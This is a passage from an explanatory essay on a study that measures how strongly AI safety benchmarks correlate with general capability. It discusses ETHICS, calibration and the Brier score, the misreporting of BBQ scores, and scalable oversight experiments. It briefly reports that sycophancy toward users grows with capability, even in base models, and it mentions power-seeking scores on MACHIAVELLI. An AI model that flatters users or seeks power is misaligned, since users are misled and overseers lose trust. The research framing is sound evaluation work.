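The average correlation between two of the capability tests was 67.5%, so several of the safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with general ability than the capability tests did with each other. The ETHICS result is awkward for Hendrycks, who had led the work on that benchmark. His 2021 paper recommends teaching models to recognise moral considerations, but the result suggests that larger models learn much of that anyway.

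Tests of behaviour gave very different results from tests of moral knowledge, and these results matched two of the predictions in the forum post. Moral knowledge improved with capability, while scores on the power-seeking part of MACHIAVELLI had a correlation of −46.1% with capability. Sycophancy got worse with capability in base models too, with a correlation of −65.6%. Base models had not been through chat training, so RLHF cannot be the only reason that more capable models flatter their users.

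The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. The Brier score, which the 2021 paper's forecasting problem could use, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. A direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines two things. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it is

Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

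The first term is the calibration error, and the second is smaller for a model that is nearly always right. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but assigns its answers 85% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60%. The first scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575 and the second scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model ranks well above the second, although only the second is calibrated. The Brier score is still suitable for judging forecasts, where accuracy also matters, but it is a misleading way to compare models' calibration.

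Companies can misuse a benchmark even when its makers warn them. BBQ includes a second set of questions with clear facts, meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on this second set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety result. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. The NSF had made a similar distinction in 2023, when it excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising accuracy on standard tasks.

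The study gives strong reason not to treat any rise in these scores as a safety achievement, but the correlations have limits. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Across such a wide range, differences in ability can largely determine the ranking, even if two equally capable models differ considerably in safety. The overall correlation does not reveal that difference, which a developer choosing between two leading models needs to know.

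A low correlation does not guarantee that a benchmark is good. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a good benchmark from a useless one.

Their criticism of scalable oversight is less convincing. They point out that GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers use in oversight experiments, mainly measure ability, but an experiment can use the same questions to measure something else, such as how much a weaker judge improves with a model's help. Wen and colleagues, for example, used reading questions to measure how often people approved wrong answers, which testing accuracy alone would not have shown.
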